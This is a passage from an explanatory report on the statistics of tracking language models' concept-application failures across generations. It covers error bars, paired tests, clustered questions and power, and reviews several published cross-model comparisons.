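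A concept test can do something similar with invented concepts. For example, the tester could define a "tern" as a three-line poem of four, six and four syllables whose first and last words begin with the same letter. The model first restates the rule, then classifies, writes and edits terns. These tasks require the same syllable counting as a haiku, but no training text contains a tern. Because the definition is in the prompt, this tests whether a model can apply a rule it has just read rather than one it has to recall, so the tester should also include some real but obscure concepts.

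Suppose the older model in the worked example fails 35% of the questions about unfamiliar concepts. If its successor fails 29%, the 6-point gain has fully transferred and can reasonably be called a gain in the ability to apply concepts. If the successor also fails 35%, the 6-point gain probably came from practice. The gain still helps anyone who works with haiku or payoff tables, but it is no reason to expect fewer failures with concepts outside the test.

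## Estimating the change and its uncertainty

Suppose the failure rate on a fixed benchmark falls from 28% to 20% between two models. Another set of questions, written to the same specification, might have shown a fall of 5 points or of 12. Before interpreting the 8-point fall, the tester needs to know how much of it could be due to chance alone.

### The failure rate and its standard error

If a model fails x of n questions, its raw failure rate is p = x/n. The standard error of that rate is

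SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) justifies this formula by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary set that the test could have used. In the potemkin benchmark, each model had about 290 classification questions and 32 generation questions. A classification rate of 0.28 therefore has a standard error of 0.026, and a generation rate of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.087. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate should contain the true rate about 95% of the time. That range is 23% to 33% for classification and 23% to 57% for generation.

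The formula breaks down on small samples. Claude-3.5 failed none of its generation tasks on psychological biases, and Mancoridis and colleagues print a standard error of zero beside that result, as if eleven answers at most had settled the matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval instead, which runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

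When a model has no failures in eleven answers, the interval for its failure rate runs from 0 to 26%. In simulations with 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer questions.

Asking each question several times makes the estimate more precise, but only up to a point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions, and repeated answers reduce only the noise in the answers. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The tester should first average the answers to each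 question, so that 290 questions asked four times count as 290 data points. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to get steadier answers. Lowering it changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between questions.

### Two models on the same questions

The simplest comparison treats the two rates as separate measurements. The standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and dividing the difference by this standard error gives a z-value. If the models were equally good, the z-value would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, the usual threshold for calling a difference significant.

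| | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 290 | 32 |
| Older model's failure rate | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Newer model's failure rate | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.035 | 0.116 |
| z-value of the fall | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The fall in generation is nearly twice as large but is much weaker evidence of improvement, because it amounts to about five answers.

This calculation ignores that both models answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and a test with many of them raises both failure rates without changing the difference much. A paired test takes advantage of this. The standard one for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one model fails. Suppose the 290 classification questions divide as follows.

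| | Newer model right | Newer model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Older model right | 196 | 13 |
| Older model wrong | 36 | 45 |

The older model fails 81 questions (28%) and the newer one 58 (20%), as before. The 196 questions that both get right and the 45 that both get wrong say nothing about which is better. That leaves 49. If the models were equally good, each of the 49 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With b questions that only the older model fails and c that only the newer one fails, the test is

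z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (36 − 13)/√49 = 3.3.

Fair coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in 500 tries. Treating the same two failure rates as separate measurements gave a z-value of only 2.3.

The gain from pairing depends on how much the models' failures overlap. If the models shared only 16 failures, about as many as unrelated models would, the paired z-value would be 2.2 and pairing would have gained nothing. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 exam questions, where pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3. The failures of successive models from one developer may well overlap more than those of these six, since such models often share training data.

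McNemar's test needs a single verdict for each question. A tester who has asked each question several times can use Miller's paired formula instead. It starts with the difference between the two models' average scores on each question. The standard deviation of those differences, divided by √n, is the standard error of the average change, where n is the number of questions.

### Why questions about one concept are not independent

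All these formulas assume that each question provides separate information. In the potemkin benchmark, ten classification questions are about haiku, ten are about strict dominance, and so on. A model that miscounts syllables will probably fail several of the haiku questions for the same reason, so the ten together provide less information than ten unrelated questions would. The Reddit questions overlap in a second way, because each post supplies two of them.

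Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if questions about the same concept are no more alike than any others and 1 if a model always gets them all right or all wrong. With m questions per concept, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. The next table applies it to the paired comparison above, with ten questions per concept.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | 290 questions are worth | z-value |
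|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 290 | 3.3 |
| 0.037 | 1.3 | 218 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 153 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 78 | 1.7 |
| 0.74 | 7.7 | 38 | 1.2 |

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports two of these correlations from real benchmarks: 0.74 for school mathematics problems that differ only in details such as the numbers, and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same project. Drawing 100 mathematics problems from ten templates instead of 100 templates raised the typical chance variation in the score from 2.7 points to 9.2. Ten poems to be classified as haiku or not are less alike than ten versions of one sum, so the potemkin correlation is probably well below 0.74. But even a correlation of 0.3 would make the fall from 28% to 20% statistically insignificant.

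When comparing two models, the tester needs to account for correlation between the differences in their scores on questions about the same concept. If haiku are equally hard for both models, that difficulty cancels out. If the newer model's developer trained it on payoff tables, it will improve on most of the game-theory questions, and the differences on those questions will be strongly correlated. The tester can calculate a standard error that allows for this correlation from the answers, using a version of Miller's formula that adds up the differences within each concept before squaring them. On three other benchmarks, Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error of a single model's score between 1.1 and 3 times as large.

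The standard errors that Mancoridis and colleagues published match the formula for independent questions, so they are probably too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the same were true of the classification example, its unpaired z-value of 2.3 would fall to between 0.9 and 1.4.

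Corrections that use only the new test's own results also become unreliable when there are few groups. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. The potemkin benchmark has 32 concepts, only nine of which are in game theory. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier models' results. On the programming benchmark, ten earlier systems were enough to predict how much grouping would increase the variation for a typical new system, usually to within a few per cent. The published answers from the seven models originally tested on the potemkin benchmark could be used in the same way.

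### How small a change the test can detect

The power of a test is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size. If the true failure rate in classification falls from 28% to 20%, an unpaired comparison on 290 independent questions has about a 62% chance of finding a significant difference. If the true failure rate in generation falls by more than a third, from 40% to 25%, the chance is only about 25%.

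Testers usually aim for 80% power, which requires the true change to be about 2.8 standard errors. At 80% power, the classification questions are enough to detect a fall from 28% to 18%, and the generation questions are enough to detect a fall from 40% to 11%. Detecting the fall from 40% to 25% would take about 150 generation questions, or roughly five per concept instead of one, and more if questions about the same concept are correlated. Detecting the three-point difference in Miller's example requires almost 1,000 questions, even with pairing.

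Low power also makes it easy to mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of no change. Epoch AI compared eight models' published scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, with its own measurements and found no significant differences. But its standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have overstated a score by 4 points without the difference being significant. The comparison rules out only large exaggerations. A tester who finds no significant fall in the potemkin rate should likewise report the range of falls consistent with the data.

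Testing many models creates the opposite problem, because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Four models form six pairs, and in a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, four equally good models produced at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Among the six real models, 5 of the 15 differences were significant before the correction and 3 after it. The seven models in the potemkin study form 21 pairs, so picking out the best and worst after seeing the results will exaggerate the difference between them. Anyone tracking models can avoid most of this problem by deciding in advance to compare each model only with its predecessor.

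### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

Comparing two of the original seven models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, resembles comparing successive releases. DeepSeek built both on the same base model, so they have the same number of parameters and the same pre-training, but it trained R1 to reason at length before answering. The z-values below are calculated from the standard errors that Mancoridis and colleagues published, and a negative value means that R1 did better.

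| Measure | V3 | R1 | Change | z-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, scaled | 0.57 | 0.47 | −0.10 | −1.4 |
| Generation | 0.38 | 0.39 | +0.01 | +0.1 |
| Editing | 0.36 | 0.52 | +0.16 | +2.3 |
| Incoherence | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.09 | −2.5 |
| Automated procedure, scaled | 0.38 | 0.50 | +0.12 | +4.2 |

The direction of the trend depends on the measure. A tester would report clear progress from V3 to R1 by tracking incoherence, a clear decline by tracking editing, and no change by tracking generation. Pooling the application tasks gives failure rates of about 31% and 32% for the two models, which hides an apparent improvement in classification and an apparent decline in editing.

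The largest z-value is the least reliable. V3 and R1 answered different questions in the automated procedure, and each group of five questions came from a single exam question, so they weren't independent. The standard errors for this procedure also look doubtful. Qwen2-VL's score of 0.82 has a printed standard error of 0.00, which would require nearly 40,000 independent answers.

The decline in editing is harder to dismiss, although 90 of the 113 editing answers concern only nine game-theory concepts. R1's failure rate was higher in all three subjects: 0.58 against 0.25 for literary techniques, 0.50 against 0.40 for game theory, and 0.55 against 0.18 for psychological biases. Classification results were less uniform, with R1 failing much less often in game theory (0.18 against 0.47) but somewhat more often on the Reddit posts (0.82 against 0.70).

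With five measures, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to 2.58. Editing falls short of that, and incoherence is borderline, since recalculating its standard errors without rounding, from the 320 texts each model judged, gives a z-value of −2.8. Paired tests on the published answers might strengthen either result, but accounting for shared concepts might weaken it. The surest protection against chance findings is to choose one main measure before seeing the results and report the others alongside it.

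### Comparing the same concepts

Two models' potemkin rates may cover different concepts, as the Qwen2-VL example showed, and this also affects the generation results for V3 and R1. The breakdown by subject implies that each model failed 12 tasks. V3's rate was 12 out of 32, or 0.38. R1's was 12 out of 31, or 0.39, because the researchers had evidently rejected one of its game-theory definitions. R1's rate is slightly higher only because its denominator is smaller.

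The effect can reverse a trend. Suppose an older model defines 30 of the 32 concepts correctly and its successor defines all 32.

| | Older model's failure rate | Newer model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 concepts that both define | 20% | 19% |
| 2 concepts that only the newer model defines | 50% (not counted) | 45% |
| Published potemkin rate | 20% | 20.6% |
| All 32 concepts | 21.9% | 20.6% |

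The newer model is better at every concept, but its potemkin rate is higher. The rate now includes its failures on two difficult concepts that it has learned to define.

The same problem arises wherever a benchmark counts failures only among successes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRODUCTWEBBENCH*, asked AI models to modify existing websites. In 674 runs the model completed everything it had to add or change, but in 190 of those (28.2%) the site failed another check, for instance because a page came up blank. A better model might have a higher failure rate among its completed runs because it completes more of the difficult changes, which probably carry a greater risk of such faults.

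On the 30 concepts that both models in the example defined correctly (the common set), the failure rate falls from 20% to 19%. The tester should also publish the number of correct definitions and the failure rate on all 32 concepts, so that readers can see progress on the other two.

A common set becomes less useful as more models join the series. The seven original models gave 13 incorrect definitions in total. If each had been for a different concept, all seven models would have correctly defined only 19 of the 32 concepts, and those would tend to be the easy ones. For a long series, it is better to choose a new common set for each pair of successive models and use the rate on all 32 concepts to track the whole period.

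### Absolute and relative decline

A fall in the failure rate from 28% to 20% is an absolute decline of 8 percentage points and a relative decline of 29%. A later fall from 10% to 5% is smaller in absolute terms but larger in relative terms, at 50%. The absolute decline matters mainly to someone who relies on a model's answers, because it is the number of fewer mistakes they can expect per hundred answers. The relative decline is often more useful for forecasting, since a rate can halve repeatedly but can't keep falling by 8 points.

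Another advantage of relative decline is that doubling the rates doesn't change it. From V3 to R1, the scaled classification rate fell by 10 points and the raw rate by 5, but the relative decline was about 18% for both. However, errors in the answer key distort relative decline more as the true rate approaches zero.

Both the absolute and the relative decline should be reported with a range. For a fall from 28% to 20% on 290 independent questions, the unpaired 95% interval is 1 to 15 points for the absolute decline and 4% to 47% for the relative decline. Extrapolating from the low end of either range over several generations would give a very different forecast than extrapolating from the high end.

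### Scores that exaggerate a jump

Some scoring rules can make steady progress look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo studied tasks where an answer counts only if every part is right in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a model gets each of L parts right with probability q, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability about q^L. For example, a Shakespearean sonnet has 14 lines, all of which must be in iambic pentameter, so L = 14. Four successive models might improve as follows.

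| Lines with a mistake | Sonnets that fail |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 13% |

The share of faulty lines falls by only four points in the last step, but the share of failed sonnets falls by 38 points. A tester who counts only whole sonnets might conclude that the last model had suddenly learned the form.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on arithmetic. The GPT-3 models' accuracy on long answers seemed to jump as the models grew, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. They also found that tests with few questions can make a weak ability look absent. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL each failed all nine game-theory generation tasks, but a model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 76% chance of doing the same. If a successor then passed three, the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly.

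Later work suggests that the scoring rule doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored exam answers by the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can change gradually. Performance still improved only after the model's pre-training loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models that differed only in their random starting point and found that their scores on an addition task formed separate clusters, even under a continuous measure.

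All-or-nothing scoring is also reasonable, since a reader who asks for a sonnet wants all 14 lines to scan. The tester should publish results for both whole sonnets and individual lines, so that readers can check a fall in failed sonnets against the change in individual lines. For generation tasks with side conditions, scoring the concept and each condition separately also helps.

### What to put on the horizontal axis

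A graph of failure rates needs a horizontal axis, and there are three main candidates.

Release dates are public, and plotting failures against them suits anyone who wants to know when failures might become rare. But this puts small, cheap models beside large ones, so the plotted line may go up and down without any model family getting worse. It is best to draw a separate line for each developer's models of a similar class.

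Training computation, where developers disclose it, is the natural choice of axis for studying the effect of scale, but it doesn't capture reasoning effort or later training methods. V3 and R1 would be close together on this axis, so the graph wouldn't explain why their editing scores differ. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which focused on training computation and model size, cautioned that no single quantity captures every aspect of scale.

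A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Plotting failures against it, unlike plotting them against either of the other axes, shows whether misuse of concepts declines as fast as other kinds of error. The index shouldn't include the concept benchmark itself or close relatives of it, because the two would then move together automatically. The index also contains errors, which usually make a relationship look weaker than it is.

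The scale of the horizontal axis also affects the shape of the trend. Suppose training computation grows fivefold each year, from 1 unit to 5, 25 and 125, and the failure rate falls by 5 points each time, from 28% to 23%, 18% and 13%. Plotted against release date, these results form a straight line. Plotted against computation on an ordinary scale, they look like a plateau, because the first fall spans 4 units and the last spans 100. A logarithmic scale makes the line straight again because each fivefold increase takes up the same distance.

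### When a model makes no mistakes

A future model that answers all 290 classification questions correctly could still have a true failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n (the rule of three). With 290 questions, a true failure rate of about 1% would still produce a perfect score one time in twenty.

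Because the questions come in groups, an upper limit of 1% is optimistic. If a model always got the questions about a given concept all right or all wrong, a perfect score would amount to only 32 independent successes, and the limit would be about 9%. Adding new concepts would lower that limit, but writing more haiku questions would hardly help. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent questions without a failure, roughly ten times as many as the benchmark contains.

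## What comparisons across generations have found

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on models from late 2025 or 2026, although its questions and labels are public. The closest comparison between generations on it is still DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and whether R1 improved on V3 depended on the measure. There is no direct evidence yet on whether newer models misuse fewer of the concepts they can define.

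Researchers have run other tests on older and newer models. A good substitute would give every model the same questions, check that each had the relevant knowledge, and compare releases of a similar class. None of the tests below does all three, but some come close enough to be informative.

### Two steep declines

The fastest improvement came on ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark of abstract puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A leading model solved 3.0% of the puzzles in May 2025, and by July 2026 another had a verified score of 92.5%.

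This decline may have little to do with comprehension failures, because the benchmark scores only the final grid. A model that never finds the rule gets the same score as one that finds it but misapplies it. If most of the early failures came from not finding the rule, nearly all of the improvement could have come from finding rules more often. Practice on similar puzzles may also have contributed.

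Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, report a slower decline over a longer period. Their program searches for a model's weak spots. It starts from existing benchmark questions and has a language model write new ones, using web searches and short Python programs to check the answers. To decide which question v to build on next, it looks for the highest value of

E(v)/N(v) + β√(log N(u)/N(v)).

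N(v) is the number of follow-up questions already written from v, and E(v) is how many of those the model got wrong. N(u) is the number of follow-up questions written from u, the question that v came from. The first term sends the search back to places where the model has failed. The second term, weighted by β, favours questions with few follow-ups so far.

The next table shows the error rates for four OpenAI models, with 100 search steps for each benchmark that supplied starting questions.

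| Starting questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 76% | 71% | 31% | 27% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 78% | 57% | 42% | 21% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 80% | 65% | 22% | 25% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67% | 57% | 47% | 41% |
| Average | 75% | 63% | 36% | 29% |

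The average fell by more than half, but unevenly. The biggest drop, 27 points, came between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, where the series switches from a small model to a full-size one. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2, the average fell only 7 points. Results on questions about common misconceptions improved least over the whole period.

Four models from the French company Mistral make a cleaner series because they all have seven or eight billion parameters, so size can't explain the fall in their error rates. The average error rate fell from 81% for the September 2023 model to 78%, 74% and finally 57% for the December 2025 model.

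However, the test isn't fixed, because the program writes different questions for each model. The error rate also depends on which language model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 got 32% wrong when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them and 46% wrong when Llama-3.3 did. That 14-point difference is twice the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2. Human reviewers also judged that only 93.6% of the questions they checked had correct reference answers. If GPT-5.2 was marked wrong on every faulty question, those questions would account for about a fifth of its 29% error rate.

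The fall from 75% to 29% is too large for such problems to explain easily. With the same budget, a program that searches for failures found far fewer in the newer models. But the failures include missing knowledge as well as misused concepts. One group of GPT-5.2's errors concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy. Huang and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses of advanced models now lie in such niches. That may be so, but a search that finds few errors on easy questions will probably move towards obscure ones anyway.

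### Ten models on the same engineering requirements

A requirement is a sentence that states what a system must do. Engineers check requirements against standard criteria, such as being "singular", which means stating only one thing. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can apply these criteria, using 13 requirements from a NASA design competition for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Ten models each checked the requirements 100 times against seven criteria, which the prompt briefly explained. Three evaluators labelled the requirements separately, then settled the answer key by discussion.

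This is the published comparison closest to a fixed concept-application benchmark. Every model saw the same questions, and a model is unlikely to fail because it doesn't know what a criterion means. The table shows the median results for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Released | Real problems found | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 24% |
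| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 25% |

GPT-5 found far more problems than GPT-4o, and none of GPT-5's three successors found as many. The paper's abstract attributes the 47% figure to an Anthropic model, but the results section attributes it to GPT-5.

GPT-4o's medians, 0% of problems found and a 15% false-flag rate, are exactly what a model would get by approving all 13 requirements. The answer sheet had a column for each of the seven criteria, one for "no issues" and one for "unsure", which makes 117 cells in all. The published rates imply that 30 of them contained a real problem and the other 87 should have stayed blank. Every requirement had at least one problem, so a mark under "no issues" was always a false flag. A model that approved every requirement would therefore find none of the problems and raise 13 false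 flags out of a possible 87, or 15%.

The jump to GPT-5 was therefore at least partly a change in how readily the model reports a problem, much like GPT-4's switch from calling numbers prime to calling them composite. Comparing the two columns helps separate readiness from skill, because a model that flagged cells at random would flag real problems and blank cells equally often. GPT-5 flagged real problems about twice as often as blank cells. GPT-5.5 flagged 30% of real problems and 25% of blank cells, which is only slightly better than random.

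The 100 runs leave little doubt about how each model does on these 13 requirements, but they can't show whether GPT-5.5 would also do worse than GPT-5 on others. With 30 problems, the 17-point difference between the two models has a standard error of about 12 points, even if the problems are independent. A second set of 20 requirements, written by engineering students, gives some support for GPT-5's lead. GPT-5 again found the most problems (61%), but GPT-5.5 (53%) did better than GPT-5.4 (42%), reversing their order on the first set.

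The settings are another possible cause. Shefa and colleagues used default settings for models whose temperature they couldn't choose. If the default reasoning effort was lower in the later releases, the share of problems found could drop without any loss of ability.

Repeated runs were essential here for a different reason. Depending on the run, GPT-5.5 found 13% to 63% of the problems and GPT-5 found 20% to 63%. Judging by this spread, a comparison of one run from each model would have shown GPT-5.5 doing better roughly 15% of the time.

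Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet lines each improved with every model tested, but Shefa and colleagues mix the two lines and describe Anthropic's progress as irregular too. In order of release, the five Claude models found 3%, 13%, 10%, 27% and 33% of the problems. The second and fourth are Sonnet models, and the others belong to the larger Opus line. Opus therefore rose from 3% to 10% to 33%, and Sonnet from 13% to 27%. Charts of "model families" often combine lines in this way. One by Deveci and Ataman numbers 22 OpenAI systems from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 Pro in a single sequence, including several "mini" models and ChatGPT Agent.

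Tracking accuracy alone can also make a model that finds some problems look no better than one that finds none. Only about a quarter of the cells contained a problem, so leaving the whole sheet blank would score 74%. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest Claude model in the study, found a third of the problems, but its median accuracy was also 74%.

The strongest claim in the paper, based on its breakdown by criterion, is that models almost always miss problems of necessity and correctness. Opus 4.7 missed the necessity problems in every run and typically missed 89% of the correctness problems. But the error rates for the seven criteria are consistent only if the set contains one necessity problem and nine correctness problems. Opus 4.7 therefore missed the same necessity problem 100 times, which is very little evidence about necessity in general. That problem is a good candidate for relabelling by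 new experts. Missing eight of nine correctness problems is better evidence of a weakness, though it still comes from one small document.

### Naming a strategy and carrying it out

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, on versions of Harold Hotelling's 1929 market model, in which two sellers choose their locations and prices, and customers weigh price against distance. Three of the eight questions required the model to reason backwards from what it could observe, for instance to infer a rival's costs from the rival's prices. For these questions, GPT-5.2 judged separately whether an answer identified the right principle and whether it applied it.

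This is the only comparison here that scores both what a model knows and what it does in the same answer. Each model answered the three questions in three wordings, three times each, giving 27 answers per model. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right principle | 8 | 10 |
| Carried it out correctly | 0 | 5 |
| Named it but didn't carry it out | 8 | 8 |
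| Failures among answers that named it | 100% | 80% |

The third row comes from a "gap" of 29.6% that the paper lists for both models. GPT-5-mini named the principle in 37.0% of answers and carried it out in 18.5%, a difference of only 18.5 points. The 29.6% makes sense if the judge recorded the gap answer by answer, counting those that named the principle but didn't carry it out. GPT-5-mini would then have named the principle in ten answers and carried it out in two of them, and its other three successes would have used the right strategy without naming it.

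On that reading, the last row is very close to a potemkin rate, and it fell from 100% to 80%. The evidence for a real decline is weak, because only 18 answers named the principle and only two of those followed through. If those two had been distributed at random among the 18, both would have been among GPT-5-mini's ten about 29% of the time. GPT-5-mini's five successes against none are more impressive, but they come from just three questions.

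The same reading changes another of the paper's findings. When prompted to state its principles, then make predictions, then decide, GPT-5-mini named the right principle in seven answers and applied it in seven. Singh concludes that this closes the gap completely, yet the paper still lists a gap of 14.8%, or four answers. Four of the seven answers that named the principle seem to have failed to apply it, while four others applied it without naming it. Comparing the two totals misses failures of this kind, which a potemkin rate is meant to count.

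GPT-5-mini was also much worse on another question, which required deciding from sales figures whether customers' travel costs grow with distance or with the square of distance. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 8.61 out of 10 and GPT-5-mini 4.22. Singh reports that the newer model made the right comparison but drew the wrong conclusion. Across all eight questions, the two models scored nearly the same, at 6.25 and 6.55.

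OpenAI trained GPT-5-mini, but not GPT-4.1-mini, to reason at length, so any difference between them could come from reasoning rather than generation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) has the same problem. It compares four OpenAI models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, on a set of business cases. Its evaluators turned reasoning on wherever a model offered it, so the later models differ from the earlier ones in both generation and reasoning.

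### Building circuits in Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, players build with blocks, including a material called redstone that carries signals like a wire. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, asked eight models to build redstone circuits, such as one that lights 32 lamps at the same moment. Each model attempted each of 25 tasks eight times, and the tasks covered five levels of difficulty.

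The researchers measured success in three conditions. First, the model worked alone. Then they gave it hints about what it needed to find out, but not the answers. Finally, they added a second AI agent that ran experiments in the game and recorded the results in a shared notebook. They attributed the remaining failures to a gap in applying knowledge.

| Model | Success alone | With hints | With hints and experiments | Remaining failures |
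|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 26.0% | 52.5% | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 21.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.5% | 42.5% | 55.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 37.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.0% | 29.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |

Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models have a smaller application gap. They write that the gap is "rapidly shrinking" for the leading models, but their table doesn't show a trend over time, because they tested all the models in one study and mostly compared different developers' products.

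The three Qwen models, all from Alibaba, come closest to a comparison across generations. Qwen3-32B is from a later generation than Qwen2.5-72B and had slightly fewer failures, despite having less than half as many parameters. Qwen3-235B, the large model of the later generation, had clearly fewer. Both results suggest progress, but a difference of 3.5 points on only 25 tasks is weak evidence.

The last column understates the relative difference between the strongest and weakest models because it includes the five tasks at the hardest level. No model succeeded at any of these, even with all the help, so they add 20 percentage points to every model's remaining failure rate. On the other 20 tasks, Gemini-3-Pro failed 20% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B failed 46%.

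The test also doesn't establish that the remaining failures are misapplied knowledge. Zhou and colleagues define the application gap as whatever their hints and experiments didn't fix, and they acknowledge that it includes spatial reasoning, writing code and keeping track of a long task. Some of the failures may well be comprehension failures. In one 32-lamp circuit, the model installed repeaters backwards. A repeater boosts a signal but passes it in only one direction, so 24 of the lamps stayed dark. The model either had this rule in the notebook and misused it or lacked the rule, and the measure counts both cases the same way.

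### The car-wash question

In 2026 a question about a car wash became a popular test of whether AI models understand what they are saying. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, since the car has to be there, but many models recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) cites wrong answers from Gemini and DeepSeek as examples of "salience bias", in which the stated distance distracts from the unstated purpose of the trip.

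In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks tested models on the carwash question in three rounds between March and May 2026. Of the 89 runs, which covered twelve model families, 34 failed. DeepSeek R1 answered wrongly in April and correctly in May, after an update. Mistral's chatbot at first answered correctly in two of three modes, but in none after the company replaced the model behind it.

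These results may not show progress or decline, because chorrocks asked each model the question only once in each setting. A model that answers correctly 30% of the time has a 21% chance of failing on the first try and passing on the second, with no change in between.

A success rate of 30% is plausible. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) asked the question repeatedly with different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct in all 20 trials, and in a further 100, when the system prompt contained only a short procedure for structured reasoning. When the researchers embedded that procedure in longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the score fell to 6 out of 20 with one prompt and 0 out of 20 with another. Changing the prompt alone could therefore move one model from complete failure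 to complete success, a larger change than most new releases produce.

Some of the wrong answers are real comprehension failures. In the trials with 6 correct answers, a text search found 7 responses that mentioned needing the car at the car wash, but only 2 of those recommended driving. An earlier study of the question, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), sorted the failures by type. About 70% treated the question as one about distance without considering the car. In about 10%, the response acknowledged that the car had to be there but still recommended walking, and only these failures clearly show a model not using a relevant fact it had.

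The blog's results for OpenAI's models depended mainly on whether reasoning was on. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with reasoning off, giving word-for-word the same wrong answer, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. chorrocks infers from the identical answers that the four models share a single response path. If so, a graph showing four failures in a row would count the same failure four times.

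Repeating this question can show how a model handles it, but not how often the model makes similar mistakes on other questions. The question is also now so well known that developers may have trained models on it, as chorrocks acknowledges when discussing Anthropic's good results.

### The comparisons side by side

In the table below, "direction" refers to failures from older or weaker models to newer or stronger ones.

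| Test | Models | Same questions for all? | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Leading models, May 2025 to July 2026 | Yes | Down sharply | Doesn't separate finding a rule from applying it |
| Search for weak spots (Huang and colleagues) | Four OpenAI and four Mistral models | No | Down | Results depend on which model writes the questions |
| Engineering requirements (Shefa and colleagues) | Five GPT and five Claude models | Yes | Down for Claude, uneven for GPT after GPT-5 | Only 13 requirements in the main set |
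| Hotelling market (Singh) | GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini | Yes | Slightly down, possibly by chance | Three relevant questions, and only one model trained to reason |
| Minecraft circuits (Zhou and colleagues) | Eight models from several developers | Yes | Lower in stronger models | Not a series over time, and the gap includes other failures |
| Car-wash question (chorrocks) | Twelve model families | Nearly, with an altered prompt for Microsoft Copilot | Mixed | One question, asked once per setting |

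## Whether scale alone closes the gap

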